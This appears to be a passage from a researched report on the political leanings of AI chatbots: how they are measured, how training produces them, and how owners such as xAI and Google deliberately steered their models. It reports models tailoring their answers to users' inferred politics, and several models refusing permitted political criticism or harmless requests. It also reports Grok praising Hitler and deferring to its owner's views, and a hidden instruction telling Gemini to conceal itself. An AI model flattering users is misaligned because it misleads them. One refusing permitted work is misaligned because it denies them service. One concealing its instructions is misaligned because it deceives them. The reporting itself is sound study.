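Sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what it infers the user believes or wants, can distort all the methods above. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this on six models with the 500 Pew questions that most divided the parties, adding one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without the sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. With it, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. When the sentence instead described the user as a "progressive Democrat", the figure rose to between 85% and 93%. By the study's distance measure, the models' answers moved about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat.

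Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models they tested respond to an anonymous questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models to predict which answer a questioner hoped to hear, without identifying the questioner, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. When they asked the models who was probably behind the questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. If so, part of the lean in a typical test comes from the models tailoring their answers to what the tester seems to want.

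The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of why it answered may not match what produced the answer. They also note that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the Republican. But if all six models ended up in roughly the same place, those that started further left would have moved further whatever the reason. Telling the models that the questioner was an academic hardly changed their answers. This fits the explanation, because the models may already have assumed they were answering an academic, but it would also happen if the models simply leaned left by default and only a partisan label changed that.

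OpenAI's test seems to contradict these results, because angry liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. The models' starting point may explain the difference. On the Political Compass, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 to +2, GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 for the Republican, a large shift that still left it closer to the centre. If a model starts on the left, even a small push to the left takes it further from neutral.

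Sycophancy also affects open-ended answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on invented news events after giving them a description of the user's political type, an opinion from the user, or both. Some models shifted their comments more in response to the description and others in response to the opinion, so a test that uses only one of these cues can miss much of a model's sycophancy. When the models got both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

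Miyazaki and Hall studied which parties five AI models recommended to invented Japanese voters. The voter's policy views changed the recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed it by at most 7. The large effect of policy views is not necessarily sycophancy, since a recommendation ought to depend on them. But for voters with left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions on the issues in question.

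Because of sycophancy, a Republican who tells a chatbot about her politics may get conservative answers even from a model that scores as left-leaning. The usual tests would then exaggerate the lean she encounters, but the chatbot may mislead her by confirming what she already thinks.

### Why tests of Grok disagree

In the Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left on average. A month earlier, the start-up Forum AI had reported that Grok leaned right. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes putting 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs to four chatbots. The company graded the 12,542 responses with AI judges that it had adjusted until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. Almost a quarter of the responses failed its neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13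 times and Gemini's 5 times. Grok's failures leaned right 4 times as often as left.

Both results can be true because Forum AI's ratio covers only the failures, whereas the Post classified every answer. Suppose that out of 100 Grok answers, 50 lean slightly left but pass the neutrality check, 30 are balanced, and 20 fail, of which 16 lean right and 4 lean left. Grok would lean left in 54 answers and right in 16, but its failures would lean right by four to one.

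Differences in subject matter probably contributed too. The Post asked general policy questions and limited answers to 30 words, while many of Forum AI's prompts were about elections and current events, and the chatbots cited sources. On election prompts, 76% of Grok's slanted answers leaned right. Grok also usually picked the Republican candidate in Convovo's test before the midterms. Its lean varied by topic in the Post's test as well, with a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights, according to The Decoder.

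Grok's political lean also changes between versions and differs by topic, so a claim about it should specify a date and a topic. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises a New York Times test, which found that xAI's updates up to July 11, 2025 had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy, and the answers to about a third to the left, mostly on social issues.

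Forum AI's mirrored prompts also show that a count of failures can't distinguish political lean from sycophancy. It gave the chatbots the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT failed both times by agreeing with whichever statement it received, which looks like sycophancy. Grok failed both times by taking the right-wing position, which looks like a political lean. Claude and Gemini passed. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI system and that Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

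### Where is the centre?

A critic who says a model leans left needs a neutral point to measure from. The Political Compass sets that point with a formula that has hardly changed since 2001. The Pew comparison places it halfway between the two parties' voters. The Post's test counts an answer as balanced if it includes both sides, while Westwood and colleagues asked American readers to judge whether answers were slanted.

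The median voter is an obvious standard for measuring political lean in a democracy. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have long supported, so by this standard they were to the left of the American public. But companies offer the same model in countries with different median voters. Publicly funded health care, for example, is a left-wing cause in the United States, but conservatives in many other countries accept it.

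Giving both sides equal space does not require choosing an electorate to measure against, but someone still has to decide which views deserve the space. Gemini scored as the most balanced model in the Post's test, and it was the only one to offer an argument for conquering territory. In February 2024, an earlier version of Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Musk's memes had harmed society more. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about". Some scholars also say that a middle position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

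Accuracy is the best standard where the facts are known. If a party disputes good evidence on vaccines or climate change, a model that reports the evidence will score as biased against that party, and correcting the "bias" would make the model less accurate. Expert opinion can help when the evidence is hard to judge, but conservatives can question the experts' politics, as they do fact-checkers'. Neither standard can settle whether the state should execute murderers. Hall told Schaul that on most political questions "you have to add your values" to the facts.

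A claim of bias is strongest when an answer is off-centre by several standards. GPT-5.5's answer on the death penalty is a good example, because it opposed the majority view, left out the other side and did not follow from any agreed fact. Scepticism about tariffs is weaker evidence of bias, since many Republicans shared it until recently and there is plenty of evidence that tariffs do harm.

### How far do the models lean?

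There is good evidence that the leading American chatbots, other than Grok, tend to favour the left on contested American questions when they know nothing about the user. Quizzes, comparisons with real voters and readers' ratings all point this way, and these methods have different enough weaknesses that one shared error is unlikely to explain all the results. Models from rival companies lean the same way, as does a model that Gab sells as conservative, so the lean alone is weak evidence of what any one company intended.

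The measured size of a model's political lean depends on the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for furthest left among six models on the Political Compass, yet readers found Google's models the least slanted, and a later Gemini model was the most balanced in the Post's test. When a model can answer at length, the lean usually appears as a mild preference at the end of an answer that covers both sides. GPT-5.5 showed that preference in most of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in fewer than a third.

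How often users encounter the lean also depends on what they ask, as AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* pointed out, and outside researchers cannot see users' questions. OpenAI estimated from its own records that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. But that is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

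## How a political lean gets into an AI model

Most leading chatbots favour the left, but tests of their answers do not identify the cause. The third premise is that the people who build them are responsible. The Dispatch, a conservative magazine, published a careful version of this engineer hypothesis in early 2024, after Google's Gemini drew black Founding Fathers and treated a right-wing activist as the moral equivalent of Adolf Hitler. According to the article, it was very unlikely that anyone at Google had told Gemini to make that comparison. The article argued that people from a mostly left-leaning company had overseen the rating of Gemini's answers and had given the model a general progressive bias, which then affected its answers on subjects nobody had planned for.

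At least three other explanations could account for a left-wing lean. The texts a model learns from may lean left. The raters, who are often contractors and not engineers, may reward left-leaning answers because of their own views or the company's guidelines. Companies may also train models to avoid answers that could bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations:

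| Explanation | Where the lean should enter | Which models should share it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views | Mainly post-training | Models whose makers have similar politics |
| Source texts | Pretraining | Models that learn from similar texts, whoever makes them |
| Raters and guidelines | Post-training | Models whose makers reward similar qualities |
| Legal and reputational caution | Filtering and post-training | Models whose makers face the same laws, customers and press |

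### What the training texts contain

Leading companies keep their training data private, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three models with public data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each collection and used two AI models to label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Between 94% and 98% of each collection was neutral. The rest leaned left:

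| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
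| Pairs of better and worse answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The labels are imperfect, but the errors probably make the imbalance look smaller than it is. On news articles that people had already classified, the two AI models correctly labelled 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

The Dispatch wondered whether Google's filter for "high-risk content" had removed conservative opinions from Gemini's training data. The filter is not public, but filtering did not have that effect on the training data for OLMo 3. Its developers filtered Dolmino 3 more heavily than Dolma 3, and Dolmino 3 had a slightly lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content. The two least curated collections, RefinedWeb and the Pile, leaned further left than both.

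Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the texts with the models' positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is not strong evidence that models copy their texts, because all six collections took the same side on each issue. A model's positions would probably correlate well even with a collection it had never seen. The researchers say their result does not establish cause.

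### Chinese state media in American models

An experiment on another kind of political text does provide causal evidence. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for documents that shared long passages with articles the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company could not remove the material just by blocking those sites.

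To test whether commercial models had been trained on such text, the researchers gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

The researchers then continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese text, on one of three sets of documents: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same events, or ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, it answered that China was not an autocracy, while the original model had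 answered that it was.

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can repeat this experiment on their models, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Research assistants who did not know which language each answer came from judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer to be more favourable to China's government 75% of the time for questions about China, and about 50% of the time for other questions. With an AI judge, the figures for questions about China were 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. In a test of 37 countries, the models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language if the country had less press freedom.

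The views of American engineers cannot easily explain these results, because the same people built the model that answers in both languages. Chinese text might be more favorable to China's government even without state media, and the ordinary web pages did move Llama 2 in that direction. Either way, the lean comes from the texts, and no engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have chosen it. Source texts could also produce a left-wing lean in English, though this study did not test that.

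### Before and after post-training

If staff, raters or guidelines add a left lean, the model should move left after pretraining. Some developers release both the finished chatbot and its base model, which has only been through pretraining. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared the two in three model families. The base models scored around zero, and the finished models scored significantly further left.

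Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, similarly compared models before and after post-training, using 46 policy questions from a large survey of American voters. On their scale, strong Democrats averaged −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Post-training moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 3 2.9 points and Meta's Llama 3.1 1.0 point. All three ended at around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats' average. Llama moved least because its base model was already at −1.7.

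Base models are hard to test, however, because they often ignore instructions or write nonsense. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that post-training might therefore only appear to add a lean. Suppose a base model favours the left-leaning answer on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions but answers at random half the time. It will give about 65 left-leaning answers. If post-training stops the random answers, the count will rise to 80 although the model's underlying lean has not changed.

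Random answers from base models probably don't explain the whole shift. When Aldahoul and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the three base models usually still gave the same answers, which random guessing would not produce. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues made base models easier to test by putting real people's survey answers in the prompt as examples (*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, 2025). They found that post-training could change the direction of a model's bias, not just reveal a lean that random answers had hidden.

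Pretraining also contributes to a model's lean. The base version of OLMo 3 gave answers that already leaned the same way as the finished model's on most issues, but less consistently. The evidence suggests that post-training sometimes strengthens an existing lean and in some models creates most of it. The engineer hypothesis predicts this, but so do the explanations based on raters, guidelines and caution.

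### A few hundred example answers

Early in post-training, a model usually learns from example answers. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested how few examples it takes to shift a model's politics. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. They then trained separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

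The right-leaning training set moved the model's answers to the right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning set moved them to the left. When asked about black people, the model trained on the right-leaning set attributed remaining racial disparities mainly to skills and preferences, not discrimination. Its score on a mathematics test hardly changed, so a company that checked only the model's abilities would not notice the shift. The training data also passed OpenAI's safety screening.

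Graham and colleagues trained another copy on 100 answers that favored country music, and its score for extreme right-wing content rose from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores may partly reflect a general loss of restraint, because the model trained on right-leaning economics also became more extreme on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, where its score rose from 0.11 to 0.31.

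The researchers made these sets one-sided on purpose, while a company's examples cover thousands of subjects. But the effect persisted when the researchers mixed in neutral data, and OLMo 3's example answers contain six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. An employee who wrote a few hundred answers about workplace policy could therefore shift a model's views on policing without meaning to. This makes the engineer hypothesis more plausible, though answers written by a contractor or another AI model could cause the same shift.

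### What raters reward

Developers call the model that learns from raters' rankings a reward model, and its scores rewards. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for how the rewards change the language model:

probability after training = probability before × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

The number β sets how much the rewards count, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Suppose a model is 1.5 times as likely to give a left-leaning answer as a right-leaning one, the left-leaning answer earns 0.5 more reward, and β is 2. Training multiplies the odds by e^1, or about 2.7, so the left-leaning answer becomes about four times as likely as the right-leaning one. If the reward model had no political preference, the odds would stay at 1.5 to 1, so neutral raters would preserve any lean the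 model had learned from the texts.

Reward models seem to have political preferences. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) gave several public reward models matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and all of them scored the left-leaning statements higher. Because that result could have reflected the raters' politics, the researchers trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the explicitly political examples they found. The new models still favoured the left in 11 of 12 cases. They were built on Pythia, whose pretraining texts had the most left-leaning mix of the four collections Ceron and colleagues examined, so the preference may predate the truthfulness training.

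Christian and colleagues tested this idea two years later, though on broader values than left and right. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Google's Gemma to words about relationships. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, one developer's Llama version preferred "Freedom" and its Gemma version "Love", although the developer had trained both on the same ratings. The base models showed the same difference, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical ratings.

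Ratings can leave part of a model's earlier character in place, and a reward model's lean is not a reliable measure of its raters' politics. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* also suggests that some raters choose the answers they think their employer wants rather than the ones that reflect their own politics. For example, a conservative contractor might reward progressive answers on the assumption that a San Francisco company prefers them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this happens, because the leading companies keep their ratings private.

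### What the written rules can do

Companies' published rules, including OpenAI's, mostly call for political balance, but a rule can favor one side without mentioning politics. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that alignment, the effort to make models honest and harmless, produces a left-leaning bias because avoiding harm and including everyone are also progressive priorities. This may explain why companies with different owners produce models with similar leanings. "Inevitable" is too strong, though, since readers judged Google's models close to neutral.

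The people who write a company's rules for its model could have real influence over it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification, which is the company's written account of how its model should behave, and then on example answers. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if their specifications differed.

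Developers nevertheless have trouble instilling the values they intend. Anthropic reported in 2026 that training on examples of good behaviour is often not enough. One form of training improved a model's results on a test that resembled the training, but not on separate audits. Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. System prompts are also unreliable. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about whether such instructions make models behave as intended.

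These difficulties are compatible with the economics experiment, because a small amount of data can change a model a great deal even when developers cannot easily get only the change they want. A company could probably produce a left-leaning model cheaply if it wanted one, but it could also give a model a political lean by accident while trying to make it neutral.

### Do models reflect their creators?

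*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) is often cited in support of the engineer hypothesis. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026). The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was, from very negative to very positive. This is closer to ordinary use than a political quiz, because the first question is just "Tell me about" someone.

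Models from different regions favoured different people. Western models gave more favourable ratings to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, and Russian models to figures friendly to Russia. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The same model's ratings also varied with the language of the prompt.

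The title goes further than this evidence. A Chinese company is likely to use more Chinese text, hire more Chinese-speaking raters and sell to more Chinese customers than an American one, and it must obey Chinese law. Any of these could make its model more favourable to China, whatever its engineers believe. Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes, but their comparison of two Chinese companies suggests a commercial one. Baidu's model was more supportive of Chinese values and policies than Alibaba's, perhaps because Baidu was aiming at the domestic market.

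The differences among American models do not match staff politics well either. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority, as a critic would expect from Elon Musk's company. Meta's models resembled Gemini, but OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude resembled Grok. Claude's resemblance to Grok would be hard to explain if models shared the politics of their makers' employees.

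Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to find the stage at which national differences appear. They presented invented disputes between two countries to seven small base models and the chatbots built from them. In one dispute, a country shoots down another's military aircraft, and the model must decide which side acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles to make sure the choice depended on the country and not the deed.

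Qwen's base model was neutral towards China, but the finished chatbot favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs of base model and chatbot, post-training moved the model in the direction expected from its maker's home country, towards China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. With so few pairs, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. Qwen was also the only chatbot that ended up clearly favouring China.

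"The humans" in the title could be staff, raters or regulators, and post-training uses data too. Bladon and Bent's results also seem to conflict with the *Nature* study, because Qwen's base model was trained mainly on Chinese text and still did not favour China, even in Chinese. This may be because Bladon and Bent asked about invented disputes, while Waight and colleagues asked about leaders and institutions, which Chinese state media covers constantly. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have biases their test does not bring out.

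### Caution about law and reputation

Fear of legal trouble can give a model's answers a political pattern that nobody at the company agrees with. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten commercial models, most of them American. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Thailand, compared with 14% of requests about five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where the restrictive countries' laws did not apply.

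Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, it nearly always cited criminal law or the ban on insulting the monarch in its reasoning. This looks like caution rather than political sympathy, because American engineers are unlikely to support the Thai monarchy. Such caution is avoidable, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

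It is harder to show that caution causes a lean to the left in American politics. Google's image generator is the most suggestive case. According to The Dispatch, the system secretly added to users' requests an instruction to "specify different genders and ethnicities" when depicting people. Someone at Google wrote that instruction, so this is better evidence of a deliberate choice than anything in the ratings. But that person's motive could have been a belief in equal representation or a fear of headlines about a product that drew only white people. The result embarrassed Google anyway, and its chief executive called the responses "completely unacceptable".

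### Which explanation fits best?

The engineer hypothesis correctly predicts that much of the lean appears in post-training. It also implies that developers with different politics should produce models with different leans, and on American questions they mostly have not. Aldahoul and colleagues placed 41 finished models on their scale of American voters, and all 41 were on the Democratic side, including several from Chinese companies. Falcon 3, from a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, was close to strong Democrats. The Grok models were the most conservative on average, so the company may make some difference, but even Gab's Arya leaned left in the Washington Post's test.

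A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that xAI's engineers may not share Musk's politics, since little is known about how they vote. Developers also often train new models on the answers of stronger ones, so a lean that began with OpenAI's employees could have spread to models built by Alibaba and in Abu Dhabi. Copying would explain why the models are similar, but it would not show that the employees' views caused the original lean.

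Source texts better explain why rival companies' models lean the same way and why one model's answers change with the language. They can't explain everything, because the base models of Qwen and Falcon were near the political centre. Raters and guidelines probably account for much of the later movement, since companies competing for the same customers are likely to reward similar answers, but the evidence is indirect. Caution explains refusals well, but it does not easily explain why a model that has fairly presented both sides of the minimum wage debate then recommends an increase.

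A model's political lean most likely gets much of its direction from the pretraining texts, and post-training makes the lean stronger and more consistent. Employees' views may contribute through the guidelines and examples they write or approve. But there is little evidence that those views are the main cause, and even less that most companies intended the result.

A company could test how much the politics of the people who train a model affect its lean. It would make several copies of one base model and give them the same guidelines, but have Democrats write the examples and rate the answers for some copies and Republicans for the others. If the copies ended up far apart politically, the trainers' politics would matter a great deal. If they all moved left by the same amount, the cause would have to be the texts the base model learned from, the guidelines or something else the copies share.

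## Deliberate steering of AI models by owners and governments

Deliberate steering occurs when an owner, employee or government official decides that a model should favour a position or avoid a subject. It differs from the political lean that texts, ratings and guidelines can give a model without anyone planning it.

Steering is not always secret or wrong. Gab markets its model as conservative, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to be even-handed, which includes holding back opinions that Claude might otherwise give. Critics object mainly to steering that users don't know about or that serves the interests of whoever ordered it.

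A model's answers rarely prove intent, because unintended bias can produce the same answers. A written instruction is much better evidence, and so is an owner's public promise to change an answer, if the answer then changes. Running the same model with and without an instruction shows the instruction's effect. The model's own account of its behaviour is weak evidence, since models often produce plausible but invented reasons. Even a written instruction does not establish who approved it or whether its author wanted all of its effects.

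### Google's historical images

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation for the historically false pictures Gemini produced in February 2024, including those of black Founding Fathers. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people and promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it.

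Google deliberately steered Gemini toward variety in its pictures without telling users, and got results it did not want. According to The Dispatch, a hidden instruction asked for the variety and ended by telling the model not to reveal the instruction. Raghavan wrote, "This wasn't what we intended", which is believable about the pictures of the Founding Fathers. His explanation does not cover Gemini's written answers, such as its refusal to draft a job listing for an oil company.

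### Unauthorised instructions at xAI

More evidence is available about Elon Musk's company xAI than about its rivals, partly because xAI let users read Grok's system prompt. In February 2025, users found a new instruction in the prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for adding the line without asking anyone, and said Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users complained. Euronews (2025) confirmed the removal and found that Grok then named Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X.

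On May 14, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player. Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claim. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which it said "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not say who made the change. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also added checks on prompt changes, because the person responsible had got round the existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

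By xAI's own account, someone at the company meant to steer Grok in both cases. Who was responsible is disputed, and only xAI's internal records could settle it. Both changes suited Musk, since one protected his reputation and the other matched his views, so it is reasonable to be suspicious when xAI blames an unnamed employee both times. But an employee could have acted to please Musk without an order from him, and Babuschkin did say that the employee behind the February change thought it "would help".

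### Musk's public corrections

Elon Musk openly sought some later changes to Grok. In June 2025, Grok's reply to a user included the claim that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On another occasion he objected to Grok's answer that "misinformation and disinformation" was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

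The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political* describes a New York Times test that shows how much such fixes changed Grok's answers. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the mid-May prompt, Grok would not answer without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, which called for "politically incorrect" answers, it replied that data associated the left with more violent incidents.

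The Times also tested a version without these instructions that xAI sells to businesses. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the tilt in the public version.

Musk chose which of the two answers about violence everyone who used Grok on X would get. That was a political decision, even though both answers could be true, since one concerns deaths and the other incidents. Musk would probably say he was correcting a bias.

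### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had added a published instruction over the preceding holiday weekend not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI apologised but blamed a different change, a software update late on July 7 that it said had unexpectedly restored some old instructions for 16 hours (*Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, The Post Millennial, 2025).

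xAI traced Grok's hateful replies to three lines in its instructions by removing parts of them and testing the result. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces the lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. Together they led Grok to repeat the hatred it found in a thread instead of refusing. xAI removed the old code and promised to publish the new prompt.

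Probably no one at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. As with Google's images, people had pushed a model in a general direction, and its output went much further than they expected. But outsiders could not fully check xAI's explanation. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people does not appear in the prompt history xAI had published.

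### Why Grok looked up Musk's opinions

Days later, users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". In another user's test, it looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

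Grok's system prompt did not tell it to consult Musk's views, although its doing so looks like steering by the owner. Willison's best guess was that Grok drew on the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used his opinions to guide its answers. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides. xAI gave much the same explanation and added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

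If this explanation is right, a model can come to favour its owner's opinions without anyone planning it. Users get Musk's view either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Stricter control over who edits the prompt would have prevented the May incident but not this one.

### Changing a prompt and retraining a model

xAI made most of these changes by editing a system prompt. A company can also steer a model by training it further or by building a new one, which differs in several ways:

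| | Editing the system prompt | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | Small for a few hundred example answers, up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a new leading model |
| Speed | Minutes or hours | Hours or days for light post-training, months for a new model |
| People needed | One, by xAI's account of February 2025 | Usually a team that prepares data, runs the training and tests the result |
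| What outsiders can see | The wording, if the company publishes it or users extract it | Changed answers, but not the data or method that changed them |
| Reach | Products that use that prompt | Every product built on the retrained model |

A prompt is therefore easier for an impulsive owner or a lone employee to use, and easier to detect and reverse. It is also less reliable. The Times found that Grok still leaned left on many social questions after Musk's changes. Musk wrote in July 2025 that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

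Retraining a model is harder than changing its prompt for one person to do unnoticed inside a company, but much easier to hide from outsiders. Grok may already be an example. In tests in April 2025, it no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have used further training or some other control. The change could also have been ordinary variation between answers, which a published prompt cannot rule out. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about these other controls.

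### A test before the 2026 midterms

Convovo's test of October 2026 shows how hard it still is to establish whether a model's political lean is deliberate. Among answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties, Grok mostly chose Republicans and GPT mostly chose Democrats. Each model answered 1,437 times, including 375 refusals by Grok and 313 by GPT.

Convovo then switched off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT in 43. Grok's preference for Republicans may therefore depend heavily on what it finds online, though the follow-up also changed the wording of the question. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) adds that Grok relied partly on conservative sources, and that the researchers noticed extra instructions,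 invisible to the user, in some requests. These instructions would be strong evidence of steering if they specified which sources Grok should trust, but no evidence of it if they dealt with the format of citations.

### Refusals to criticise governments

Steering can also mean getting a model to avoid a subject. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test in which ten models refused more often to criticise governments with restrictive speech laws than to criticise other governments. Researchers in Australia ran the test in March 2026, putting seven kinds of request to each model in English. The models came from six companies, including Meta, which funds the Board through an independent trust.

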